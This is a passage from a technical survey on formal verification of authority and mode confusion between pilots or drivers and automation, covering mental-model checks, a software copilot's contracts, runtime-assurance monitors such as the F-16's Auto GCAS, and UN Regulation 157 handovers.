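The modelled pilot never forgot anything until Rushby added a rule named "whoops", which can reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. With no other changes, the search found many errors.

Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when the limit is armed, and had the pilot reset their belief to match the light before every action. He also relaxed the requirement so that the pilot's belief and the automation had to agree only immediately after the pilot acted. The search then found no errors, and Rushby concluded that the design would not surprise a forgetful pilot who follows the light.

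This result depends heavily on the pilot reading the light. The original, unrepaired autopilot would also pass the relaxed check if it had the same light and button restriction. After "near" disarmed the limit, the light would go out. The pilot would learn from it that the limit was off, select vertical speed, and correctly predict what would happen next. Yet the simulator already had such an indicator, the window that went from "ALT" to blank, and the captain had a tenth of a second to notice it.

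The relaxed check also misses cases where the pilot does nothing. Suppose a pilot forgets that the limit is off and believes it is on. They see no reason to touch the controls, so the model never compares their belief with the autopilot's actual state, and the aircraft climbs through its altitude.

Rushby acknowledged that his method covers only a small part of human cognition and leaves out, for example, heavy demands on a pilot's attention. He described it as a way to search for bad designs, not to prove there are none, and expected it to supplement experiments with pilots. His models had between 7 and 14 states, and no search took more than a quarter of a second. He suggested using the same comparison to check an instruction manual against the system it describes, or to find where an Airbus A320 pilot's expectations would be wrong in an A340.

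### What the display has to distinguish

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also compared a model of the machine with a model of the user's understanding. According to Bolton and colleagues, they and others applied the approach to an autopilot, a cruise control system and an automatic landing system. Degani and Heymann then calculated the simplest adequate mental model for a pilot and treated it as a specification for the display, instead of guessing the pilot's model and searching for errors.

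The designer first groups together the machine's states that the user doesn't need to tell apart. An algorithm then merges states within each group, as long as the user can still predict which group comes next.

Suppose a pilot using Rushby's final autopilot needs to distinguish only climbing, levelling off and holding altitude. The vertical speed and airspeed modes can merge, because both are ways of climbing and every event has the same consequences in both. Climbing with the limit armed cannot merge with climbing without it, since only the first leads to a level-off at the set altitude. Holding altitude must also remain two states, because what happens when the climb resumes depends on whether the limit is armed. The seven states therefore reduce to five, and a display that shows fewer than five will sometimes leave the pilot unable to predict what the autopilot will do.

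This avoids the difficult task of finding out what a particular pilot believes. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for them to "run". Denis Javaux tried to model this imperfection directly. He started with complete knowledge of an autopilot and let the rarely used parts decay, which produced a modeled pilot who became confused in rare conditions.

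Joshi and colleagues proved a related property for a model of a flight guidance system, the component that computes pitch and roll commands. They showed that any two states with different modes produce different displays on the active side of the system. They used a theorem prover because the branching-time logic in their model checker could not express a comparison between two arbitrary states. The proof does not establish that a pilot will look at the display.

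### Design features linked to mode confusion

Leveson's group took another approach, which was to list the features of a design that tend to confuse people. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, give her six categories:

| Feature | What happens |
|---|---|
| ambiguous interface | The same input or display means different things in different modes. |
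| inconsistent behaviour | Similar tasks need different actions. |
| indirect mode change | The automation changes mode without a command from the operator. |
| operator authority limit | The automation restricts what the operator can command. |
| unintended side effect | An action has an extra effect that the operator did not expect. |
| lack of feedback | The operator cannot tell what the automation is doing or is about to do. |

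The MD-88 incident involved at least two of these features, an indirect mode change and poor feedback. Rodriguez and colleagues found others in a flight management system that they based loosely on the MD-11's pilot guide. During a descent, the system displays "ADD DRAG" if the aircraft is too fast and "REDUCE DRAG" if it is too slow. Although the messages look like a pair, only the first requires the pilot to act, by applying the speed brakes. After the second, the system itself adds thrust if the speed falls far enough.

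In the same design, if the aircraft is flying too fast as it nears an altitude with a speed limit, the system can interrupt the descent and level the aircraft off. A message about the speed appears, but the mode display does not change. The pilot is not told that the descent has stopped, or that it will resume once the aircraft has slowed down.

Authority limits are on the list even though designers add them to prevent hazards. Joshi and colleagues warn that a limit may block a manoeuvre the pilot needs in an emergency, that the pilot may not know the limit is active, or that the pilot may rely on a limit that does not apply in the current mode. They treat ignored commands as a special case, in which the system discards an input because it has no meaning in the current mode. The dead button in Rushby's final design is an example.

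To find ignored commands, an analyst tries to prove that every input causes some visible change. Each failure of the proof identifies a command that the system can ignore. Joshi and colleagues use the term exploration for this technique of stating something that is probably false to learn from the counterexamples. They also used it to find every way into a default mode called roll hold. People familiar with the system had listed 19 ways, but attempts to prove the list complete failed until it had 21.

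Their model contained only discrete inputs, such as buttons and switches, so they could not analyse limits on the throttles or on the control column, where the Nagoya crew had their problem. A feature flagged as suspicious is also not necessarily an error. Useful automation cannot avoid some indirect mode changes, and Joshi and colleagues leave it to pilots and human factors specialists to decide which ones matter. More recently, *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, including Leveson, 2023) adapted a broader method of hazard analysis to the problem.

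### Predicted conflicts in a flight simulator

In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tested whether conflicts predicted by a formal model trouble pilots. They objected that Rushby's method requires assumptions about what the crew wrongly believes. The pilot in their own model understands the autopilot perfectly but can miss a change of mode.

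They used a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. One token marks the autopilot's actual state, and another marks the state the pilot is aware of. A mode change moves both tokens if the pilot commands or notices it, but only the autopilot's token if the pilot misses it. Some later transitions require both tokens to be in matching places, so a missed change blocks them, and a program can detect the blockage. They analyzed an autopilot of their own design this way and found three such mode changes.

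Ten light-aircraft pilots then flew a scenario that contained all three situations. Pizziol and colleagues had told them the purpose of the experiment, trained them in the simulator for an hour, and had them practise recovering from each one. The pilots also had to explain the autopilot's logic correctly before the test.

| Situation | Pilots who met it | Pilots who resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot climbs to avoid excessive speed after the pilot has told it to level off. | 9 | 1 |
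| A brief excess of speed disconnects the autopilot. | 10 | 7 |
| The autopilot levels off during a descent because of high speed. | 9 | 1 |

In the first situation, air traffic control had told the pilots to level off because of another aircraft 600 feet above them. The eight who climbed too high said afterwards that they had not noticed the mode change or the altitude. They had been busy programming the autopilot. In the third situation, most pilots noticed something was wrong, but only one reported understanding it, and the rest thought the autopilot had failed.

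The second situation was an authority transfer that the pilot had not accepted. The autopilot disconnected, and because the overspeed alarm had priority, the usual disconnection alarm did not sound. All ten pilots noticed, probably because they were already watching the altimeter as they approached their assigned altitude. Even so, half of them took no relevant action for at least 18 seconds.

The experiment was small, the pilots had less experience with automation than airline crews, and all of them faced the three situations in the same order. It is still evidence against the idea that training can make up for a confusing design, because the pilots had explained and practised the same mode changes shortly beforehand. The formal model treated the three conflicts as equivalent, but seven of ten pilots resolved one and almost none resolved the other two. Pizziol and colleagues add that their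 method may miss some conflicts.

### A software copilot and a pilot with final authority

A pilot's beliefs are hard to observe, but the procedures pilots are supposed to follow are written down. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) modelled the pilot through these procedures. They studied urban air mobility, meaning short flights within and around cities, and built a software copilot for a simulated AW609, an aircraft that takes off vertically. The copilot follows rules drawn from airline training for two-person crews. For example, it waits for the pilot to acknowledge its reports, and the pilot has the final say in every decision.

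The study covers two emergencies. In one, tall buildings disrupt the GPS signal. The copilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser sensor and an inertial sensor, reports that GPS is unreliable, and waits for the pilot to agree or disagree. In the other, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing. The copilot then proposes another landing site, which the pilot can accept or reject in favour of an alternative.

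Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote an assume-guarantee contract for each member of the team. Contracts let an engineer split a large proof into smaller ones. The engineer first proves that the contracts together imply the rules for the whole team, without looking at how any component works inside, and then proves separately that each component satisfies its own contract.

The pilot's contract requires an answer, "agree" or "disagree", exactly when the copilot reported an unreliable sensor one step earlier. The copilot's contract determines which sensor the aircraft uses next:

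| Pilot's answer about the active sensor | Did the copilot recommend a replacement? | Active sensor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| agrees that it is unreliable | yes | the recommended sensor |
| agrees that it is unreliable | no | unchanged |
| disagrees | yes or no | unchanged |
| no answer | yes or no | unchanged |

Under one of the nine proven team rules, the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable. The third row of the table shows why. The rule follows from the copilot's contract alone, so it holds even if the pilot does not always do their duty.

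Another rule does depend on the pilot. It allows an unreliable sensor to remain active only if the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor became unreliable in the current step, or no reliable sensor was available in the previous step. A pilot who doesn't respond to the copilot's fault report breaks this rule. The pilot still has the authority to decide but doesn't use it, and the aircraft continues to navigate by a sensor that the copilot reported as faulty.

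The copilot calls a sensor unreliable only when the position it reports is not close enough to that of any other sensor. Agreement always involves at least two sensors, so the team could prove that there is never exactly one reliable sensor. But if two sensors failed in the same way, the copilot would count both as reliable and advise the pilot to stop using the only correct one.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognise that nobody can impose requirements on a person as they can on software. They suggest testing the pilot's contract in a simulator, or having the interface enforce parts of it. For instance, the display could disable the "abort landing" option outside the landing phase. This would make the contract hold by adding an operator authority limit, one of the features on Leveson's list.

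### From the contract to the copilot's rules

The team proof applies to the real copilot only if its software satisfies the copilot's contract. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had written the software in Soar, a system for building agents from "if … then" rules. They developed a program that translates these rules into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker. For example, one rule selects the takeoff procedure if the aircraft is in takeoff, is in vertical flight, and has its throttle below 0.9. The program translates this rule into a state-machine step that can occur only when these conditions hold.

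They also needed a simple model of the aircraft's behavior, such as how altitude responds to throttle. Without it, the model checker returned counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. They ran 24 queries for the sensor emergency and 26 for the aborted landing, to check things like whether the copilot could reach a given state and whether it responded to a fault.

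One query corresponds to the rule about changing sensors. It states that the choice of a new sensor stays empty until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees:

(new sensor = none) U (sensor fault ∧ pilot agrees)

Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that this "until" formula passed, and acknowledge that it does not exactly match the contract. The mismatch matters for authority because, as with the train's brake command, the formula is false for any run in which the awaited agreement never comes. If it holds for every run of the model, then the pilot never persistently refuses in the model, and refusal is the case that the team rule is meant to protect. The formula also does not restrict the copilot after the first agreement. Using the weaker form of "until" and repeating the requirement for every later change of sensor would bring it closer to the contract.

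The copilot's software also did not represent a "recommended sensor", although the contract refers to one. The team had developed the contracts and the software in parallel, and the two had diverged. They recommend writing the software from the contracts in future and updating both together.

### Nine errors and a false pass

Simulation and formal checks together revealed nine errors:

| Type of error | Number | Examples |
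|---|---|---|
| copilot's design | 5 | no response to the pilot's "agree" or "disagree"; no response to the pilot's choice after an aborted landing; a throttle above its maximum |
| translation into the model checker | 2 | whole-number variables that should have allowed fractions |
| copilot's requirements | 1 | misplaced parentheses in the rule for recommending a sensor |
| assumptions about the operator | 1 | a landing site selected one step too late |

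Two of the five design errors concerned the pilot's decisions. In one, separate interface software handled the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", so the copilot had no rule for it. A pilot in the simulator might never have noticed, but a proof about the copilot alone would not have covered the pilot's final authority. In the other, the copilot did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before suggesting it, so a pilot with full authority could have approved a change to a second faulty sensor.

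The most worrying mistake was an incorrectly declared variable for the air brake, which let properties pass when they should have failed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't explain the mechanism, but a bad declaration can, for example, leave a model with no possible runs. Every statement beginning with "in all runs" is then true, including both "the copilot always obeys the pilot" and "the copilot never obeys the pilot".

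They found the mistake because they noticed that false properties were passing. Engineers who check only the properties they hope are true would see every one pass and have no reason to suspect a mistake. The exploration technique that Joshi and colleagues use offers some protection because it starts with claims that should fail.

### When the pilot does not answer

Bhattacharyya and colleagues left to future work the cases where the pilot responds late or not at all, such as when a pilot with a high workload does not respond to an alert. The eight pilots in the French simulator also reported a heavy workload when they missed the first mode change, so the contract assumes a response in the conditions where one is least certain. An LLM agent that waits for a person to approve a payment depends on a similar assumption.

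A task model is a more flexible way to describe a person's duties. It divides a goal into activities and the activities into single actions, and sets conditions for when each may start, repeat or end. Matthew Bolton, with Siminiceanu and Bass, developed a language for such models called the enhanced operator function model (EOFM). Their translator converts the models into input for a model checker, so an analyst can check the person's task, the interface and the machine together.

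In one example, a driver uses cruise control on a road with traffic merging from the side and a traffic light at the end. The driver must keep to a chosen speed, avoid merging cars, and respond to the light. The model checker found a way for the car to run a red light. The driver sets the cruise control, accelerates to get ahead of a merging car, and stays at the higher speed. When the driver sees the red light and lifts their foot from the accelerator, the car slows only to the cruise speed and continues through the junction at that speed.

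Every action in this sequence is part of the normal task, and the cruise control works as designed. The driver has authority over the speed and can take back control at any time by braking. The accident happens because lifting a foot from the accelerator slows the car when the cruise control is off, but returns control of the speed to the cruise control when it is on.

A task model can also include mistakes. Bolton and colleagues describe one method that automatically adds errors to each action, up to a maximum the analyst chooses, and another that reproduces lapses of attention. In the sensor alert example, the first method could let the pilot omit one answer. The model checker would then confirm that the copilot still never changes sensors against the pilot's wishes, but would return a counterexample to the rule limiting how long a faulty sensor stays active. This check would not show how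 often pilots fail to answer, which requires a probabilistic model of the person.

In a study of an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves doses of painkiller, Bolton and Bass found that adding a task model to a large system model can reduce state explosion by making the combined model smaller. Without a task model, the search has to consider every button press in every state. A task model rules out most of these combinations, because people following a procedure press only a few buttons at each stage. Bolton and colleagues caution that this may not hold for all systems, particularly those with several operators. Adding human errors makes the combined model larger, since each one restores some of the behaviour that the task model excluded, so analysts can allow only a small number at a time.

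A designer can sometimes remove the need for an assumption about the person. Bolton and colleagues describe a formal model of a cash machine in which customers stop once they have achieved their main goal. The original machine gave out the money first, so a customer could leave without their card. The improved design made the customer take the card before the money appeared, and a theorem prover confirmed that the error could no longer occur. Similarly, if the pilot doesn't answer the sensor alert within a set time, the copilot could switch to a reliable sensor and let the pilot reverse the change. That would prevent a silent pilot from leaving the aircraft on a faulty sensor, but it would give the copilot some of the authority that the original rule reserved for the pilot.

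Bhattacharyya and colleagues also planned to extend their method to a copilot that learns. Soar can create new rules from experience, but their translator converts a fixed set of rules once. If the copilot learned a new rule during a flight, the 50 queries would apply to the earlier version, and somebody would have to translate and check the new one before relying on it.

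## Runtime monitors that take control away

Runtime assurance leaves a learning component, such as Bhattacharyya and colleagues' copilot, unverified and limits its effects, so engineers don't have to recheck it as it learns. If a runtime monitor detects that the system is close to an unrecoverable state, a switch gives control to a simpler, verified component. This is an override because the component that loses control can't block the transfer.

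### The simplex architecture

The most common design is the simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the aviation standard of that name, trace the term to 1998. The architecture has four parts:

1. An untrusted controller normally runs the system. It can be a neural network, complicated software or a person.
2. A trusted fallback can make the system safe by simple means, such as full braking.
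3. A monitor repeatedly compares the state of the system with a boundary.
4. A switch passes on the untrusted controller's commands inside the boundary and the fallback's commands outside it.

The monitor has to switch well short of the accident, while the fallback can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash.

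Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, or the system can simulate the fallback during operation. The computer then predicts where the untrusted controller's next command would lead and what the fallback would do from there. If that path avoids danger and ends in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a standstill, the switch accepts the command. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, from a state that passed the same test one step earlier.

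Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback in a simulated test can be unverified. The system stores the last path that passed and follows it if the fallback fails to produce another. Simulation also suits complicated systems, whose recoverable states are hard to calculate in advance, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

### NASA's proof rule

*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (NASA's Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) uses a proof assistant to prove a general rule for simplex systems. It models each system as a hybrid program, which combines discrete steps, such as switching controllers, with continuous motion.

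Let α be the untrusted controller, β the fallback, S the safety property, and M the condition the monitor checks. The system runs α if M holds and β if it doesn't, and repeats this choice any number of times. Because the monitor checks M only every τ seconds, α can stay in control for up to τ seconds after M fails. The engineer therefore also chooses a condition G that describes states from which β can maintain S.

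To prove that S always holds, it is enough to prove three things:

| Obligation | What the engineer proves |
|---|---|
| safe start | At the start, S holds, and so does M or G. |
| safe and recoverable under α | From any safe state in which the monitor lets α run, every monitored run of α ends with S true, and with M or G true. |
| safe under β | From any state in which G holds, S stays true however long β runs. |

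"M or G" means that if the monitor's condition has failed, the system is still in a state the fallback can handle.

α appears only in the second obligation, which doesn't require anyone to examine how α works. In NASA's example of a braking vehicle, the proof uses only the fact that α's acceleration never exceeds a given maximum. A neural network, a person or a random number generator would all qualify, and an engineer could replace one with another without repeating the proof. Somebody still has to establish the maximum, and the engine's power is a better basis for it than a promise about the software.

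### A car that must stop within 100 metres

Suppose a car starts from rest, 100 metres from a limit it must not cross. It can accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s². The fallback brakes fully until the car stops, and the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds. The thresholds printed in Slagel and colleagues' draft subtract a time from a speed, so those below come from the equations of motion instead.

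A car braking at 5 m/s² from speed v stops in v²/10 metres. Following NASA's choice of G, the car may travel the first 50 metres before the brakes come on, which leaves the other 50 for stopping. It can stop in that distance from a speed of at most √500, or about 22.4 m/s, so G is "position at most 50 metres and speed at most 22.4 m/s".

In the worst case, the car only just passes a check and then accelerates as hard as it can until the next one. It gains 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 m/s, so its speed at the check can be at most 19.9 m/s. It also travels up to 19.9 × 0.5 + ½ × 5 × 0.5², or about 10.6 metres, so its position at the check can be at most 39.4 metres. The monitor has to switch if the car exceeds either threshold.

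The three obligations now hold. The car starts inside both thresholds, it is still within G half a second after passing any check, and braking from G stops it before the limit.

A car that starts from rest can't exceed 19.9 m/s before it has travelled 39.4 metres, so checking its position would be enough. The proof also needs the speed threshold because the second obligation covers every safe state, including those where the car is already moving fast.

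Slagel and colleagues say that working on the proof was what revealed the limit on the time between checks. A slower monitor has to take control earlier:

| Time between checks | Speed threshold | Position threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 21.9 m/s | 47.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 19.9 m/s | 39.4 m |
| 1 s | 17.4 m/s | 30.1 m |
| 2 s | 12.4 m/s | 15.3 m |

At about 4.5 seconds, both thresholds reach zero and the untrusted controller can't move the car at all.

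Fixed thresholds are easy to check but can be very cautious. The monitor takes control at 39.4 metres even from a car moving at 2 m/s, although the car could stop in less than 4 metres even after half a second of full acceleration. A monitor that calculated the stopping distance from the actual speed could wait until about 96 metres.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that adjust a command to the nearest permitted one instead of replacing the controller. For the car, such a filter could restrict how fast the spare distance shrinks. The spare distance is how far short of the limit the car would stop if it braked fully now. At 60 metres and 18 m/s, it is 7.6 metres. If it may shrink by no more than its own length per second, here 7.6 m/s, the car must brake at 2.9 m/s² or harder. The filter would replace a driver's request to accelerate with 2.9 m/s² of braking, but leave a request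 for 4 m/s² of braking unchanged. Because the driver keeps some choices and loses others, a variable that records a single holder of authority doesn't describe the arrangement well.

### When the pilot is the untrusted controller

In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force uses on F-16 fighters, the untrusted controller is the pilot. On 5 May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An altitude warning sounded, and the instructor, flying nearby, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

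Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the student woke to the instructor's calls and began to pull up, but by then the system had activated. The instructor couldn't tell whether the student or the system had recovered the aircraft. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that they found out after the flight from a recording of the cockpit display.

Auto GCAS uses the simulation method. As Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) describe in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, it continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares that path with a profile of the ground ahead, taken from a digital map. If the path touches the profile, the system starts the recovery.

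The Air Force had previously tried warnings. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so many came when pilots didn't need them, and pilots learned to ignore them. Some pilots missed warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. An automatic recovery doesn't have to allow for a person's reaction time, so it can wait until the pilot could no longer avoid the ground. A system that can take control may therefore interrupt pilots less often than one that only advises them.

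Developers used a 1995 study to decide how late the system should act. Pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. According to *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a late recovery can also annoy pilots if it is too gentle, because they may think they could have waited longer and pulled harder.

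### What the pilot can still refuse

Pilots insisted on final authority, so the test team at first let them override a recovery at any time. After flight tests, the team decided to restrict this. An account carried by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes the engineer Mark Skoog as saying that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft drop hundreds of feet. The team made the test aircraft ignore the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, within limits, or cancel the recovery with a paddle switch on the control stick.

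The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for Auto GCAS also let the pilot interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose the level of protection, and turn the system off. In van der Hoek and colleagues' terms, the machine can take first-order control of the aircraft, but the pilot keeps second-order control over whether it may do so. An unconscious pilot can't interrupt a recovery, but one who is awake but disoriented might interrupt a recovery that the aircraft needs.

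Griffin and colleagues give the system's three main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might conflict with either of the first two, the system becomes inactive. It doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, for example, or after a failure in a subsystem it depends on.

Shapiro reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 1 in 560 attempts. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service since September 2014.

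The same architecture can give authority to the person instead. Nagarajan and colleagues describe three other systems, two of which use a pilot as a fallback:

| System | Normally in control | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | pilot | automatic pull-up |
| learning autopilot for small aircraft | machine-learning autopilot | trusted software, then the pilot |
| experimental aircraft | neural-network controller | human safety pilot |
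| cargo drone with a permitted flight area | flight software | automatic end to the flight |

If a pilot is the fallback, NASA's third obligation becomes an assumption about a person, much like the pilot's contract in the copilot study. Cars that prompt their drivers to take over rely on the same kind of assumption.

### Giving control back

In the simplest design, which Hobbs and colleagues call unlatched, the untrusted controller regains control as soon as the system is back inside the boundary. The controller may then head straight for the boundary again. The resulting rapid switching, known as chatter, can wear out machinery and give passengers a rough ride. In a latched design, the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS releases control once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, while other systems wait for a person to approve the return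 or to restart a computer.

The fallback in the braking example may never give control back. If the car stops beyond 39.4 metres, M remains false and the fallback keeps the brakes on. The proof still holds, because S only requires the car to stay short of the limit.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues extended their rule to cover switching back to the untrusted controller. A second monitor keeps the fallback in control while a condition N holds. The engineer must prove that M is true whenever N is false, so that the untrusted controller regains control only in a state where it is allowed to run.

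One example involves two drones flying towards each other. Suppose they must stay at least 50 metres apart, and neither flies faster than 15 m/s. The fallback accelerates one drone sideways at 4 m/s², so it takes 5 seconds to move 50 metres. The monitor checks only every half second, so the drones could approach each other for 5.5 seconds at a combined 30 m/s, covering 165 metres. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback when they are 215 metres apart. The untrusted controller regains control once the other drone is more than 50 metres behind.

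Slagel and colleagues also proved a rule for showing that control can return. The rule establishes that at least one run leads back to a state where M holds, but not that every run does. A fallback that could give control back but never did would therefore satisfy the rule.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out the limits of monitors that can only halt a program. Such a monitor stops the program before a forbidden step. To enforce a property, it must halt every run that would violate the property and let all others continue.

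Schneider showed that a monitor that works by halting the system can enforce only safety properties. If a run violates the property, the monitor must halt it after some finite beginning. Its decision depends only on what has happened so far, so it also halts every other run that begins the same way. This is correct only if all of those runs violate the property too. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has such a beginning.

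A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce every safety property. For example, a rule might require that someone answer a request, or that a safe stop begin, within a deadline. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the deadline still passes. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) separates events a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor that can begin the safe stop itself can enforce the deadline rule.

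*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can hold back actions and insert new ones, which lets them enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. Suppose a bank's program must follow each debit with a matching credit, but has no deadline for doing so. A monitor that halts the program after a debit could cause the violation it is supposed to prevent. A monitor that can hold back actions delays the debit until the program issues the credit, then releases both. If the credit never comes, neither takes effect.

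This works only if the monitor can delay an action without causing harm. It can often delay an LLM agent's tool call, but it can't pause a car moving at 20 m/s while it waits for the driver's next action. Halting the car's controller wouldn't enforce the 100-metre limit either, since a car without commands keeps rolling. A simplex system has to replace the controller's commands early enough for the new ones to work.

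### Conditions for a guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind depends on a boundary that sensors can measure, enough time to act after the system reaches it, and a fallback known to be safe from there. Auto GCAS has a measurable boundary because it compares a flight path with a map. It doesn't try to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken. When measurements may be wrong, the monitor must take control from the untrusted controller earlier. If the car's position could be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor would have to switch at a reading of 37.4 metres instead of 39.4.

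A mistake about the fallback can be much more serious. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 83 metres to stop from 22.4 m/s. If it starts braking at the edge of G, it would stop 33 metres beyond the limit, even though the monitor switched exactly when the proof required.

ASTM F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM International published in 2017 and revised in 2021, turns these conditions into a design procedure. As Nagarajan and colleagues describe the draft of the 2021 edition, the designer lists the conditions in which the untrusted function is meant to operate. For each one, the designer must provide a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe, or forbid the untrusted function from operating there. The monitor, switch and fallback also need the level of assurance that regulators would otherwise require of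 the untrusted function.

The 2021 edition includes a version of the rules about who holds authority. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, quotes the edition's requirement that "there is always exactly one RTA output source" (RTA stands for runtime assurance). This requirement covers only the output of the switch, and the pilot in the learning autopilot example can bypass the switch by taking the control yoke.

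Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the fallback is safe when it starts from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it. They also recommend that whatever disables the untrusted function should not disable the monitor or the fallback. A speed sensor shared by all three would break this rule, because it could disable them all if it froze.

They suggest that a more safety-critical monitor may be allowed more false alarms. Experience with Auto GCAS is a reason for caution, since pilots who can turn a system off may do so after a false alarm and lose its protection. The suggestion is easier to accept when the untrusted controller is software that cannot turn the monitor off.

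NASA's recommendations and the ASTM standard differ on how much checking the untrusted function still needs. The standard supports runtime assurance for functions that have not gone through the usual development checks, but warns designers not to substitute it for good design. Brat and Pai keep the usual obligations in place because the untrusted function could interact with the rest of the aircraft in ways the monitor doesn't cover. In the braking example, the monitor checks only speed and position, so a controller that swerved into the next lane would satisfy all three of NASA's obligations.

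## Handing control between an automated vehicle and its driver

In cars with conditional automation, the driver is the fallback, and the car stops automatically if the driver doesn't respond. Engineers call this Level 3, on a scale from 0 to 5. A Level 2 driver has to supervise the car throughout, while a Level 3 driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car issues a request.

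The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving one such feature, automated lane keeping. It covers speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes. Four later supplements changed details such as the rules for lane changes, but the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an online list of amendments, show no change to the handover times.

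### The regulation as a state machine

The main rules fit into four states:

| State | Who drives | What ends the state | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | driver | The driver deliberately activates the system, and seven conditions hold. | active |
| active | system | The system detects a situation it must hand back, or a driver who seems unavailable. | takeover request |
| takeover request | system | At least 10 seconds pass and the driver has not taken over. | stopping |
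| stopping | system | The car comes to a standstill. | off, with hazard lights on |

The seven conditions include a belted and available driver, a suitable road and a working data recorder. If one of them is no longer met later, the system generally has to issue a takeover request at once. It keeps driving during the request and may slow down. After a severe failure, it may skip the ten-second wait and begin stopping the vehicle immediately.

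The driver can switch the system off from any of the three states in which it drives. The driver can do this by holding the steering wheel and using a dedicated control, which must resist accidental presses. Steering firmly enough also switches it off, as does braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a request or a stop, the driver only has to take hold of the wheel and look attentive.

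The last row of the table breaks the rule that no transfer happens without acceptance. When the car reaches a standstill, the system switches off and the driver becomes the holder, even if they are unconscious. The regulation limits the harm by requiring manual input before the car moves off again.

Braking shows why authority belongs to a function and not to the whole car:

| Driver's action | Hands on the wheel? | Result |
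|---|---|---|
| brakes harder than the system | yes | The system switches off. |
| brakes harder than the system | no | The driver controls the speed, the system keeps steering, and a takeover request begins. |
| switches on the indicator | either | A takeover request begins. |

A driver who brakes with both hands in their lap might reasonably believe they have switched the system off, because braking switches off ordinary cruise control. This is the ambiguous interface on Leveson's list, where one input has two meanings. The regulation does prevent a related confusion by forbidding the system, when it switches off, from automatically passing control to a less capable assistance system that continues to steer or hold the speed.

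### Three clauses as timed formulas

Let "begin" be the start of a takeover request, "stop" the start of the stopping manoeuvre, and "off" the moment the system switches off. G<10 means "throughout the next 10 seconds".

| Clause | Formula |
|---|---|
| The car doesn't start stopping within 10 seconds of a request, except after a severe failure. | G (begin → G<10 (stop → severe)) |
| The warning becomes more urgent within 4 seconds, unless the request has already ended. | G (begin → F≤4 (escalate ∨ off ∨ stop)) |
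| If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts stopping. | G (begin → F (off ∨ stop)) |

A runtime monitor can detect violations of the first two properties. The third is a liveness property, because the regulation sets an earliest time for the stop but no latest time. A car that kept warning a sleeping driver for an hour would not violate this formula, though it would violate the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk.

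A planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, implicitly limits how late the car can issue the request, because the car must be able to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit for this manoeuvre. It must therefore issue the request at least 524 metres before the event, unless it slows down during the request.

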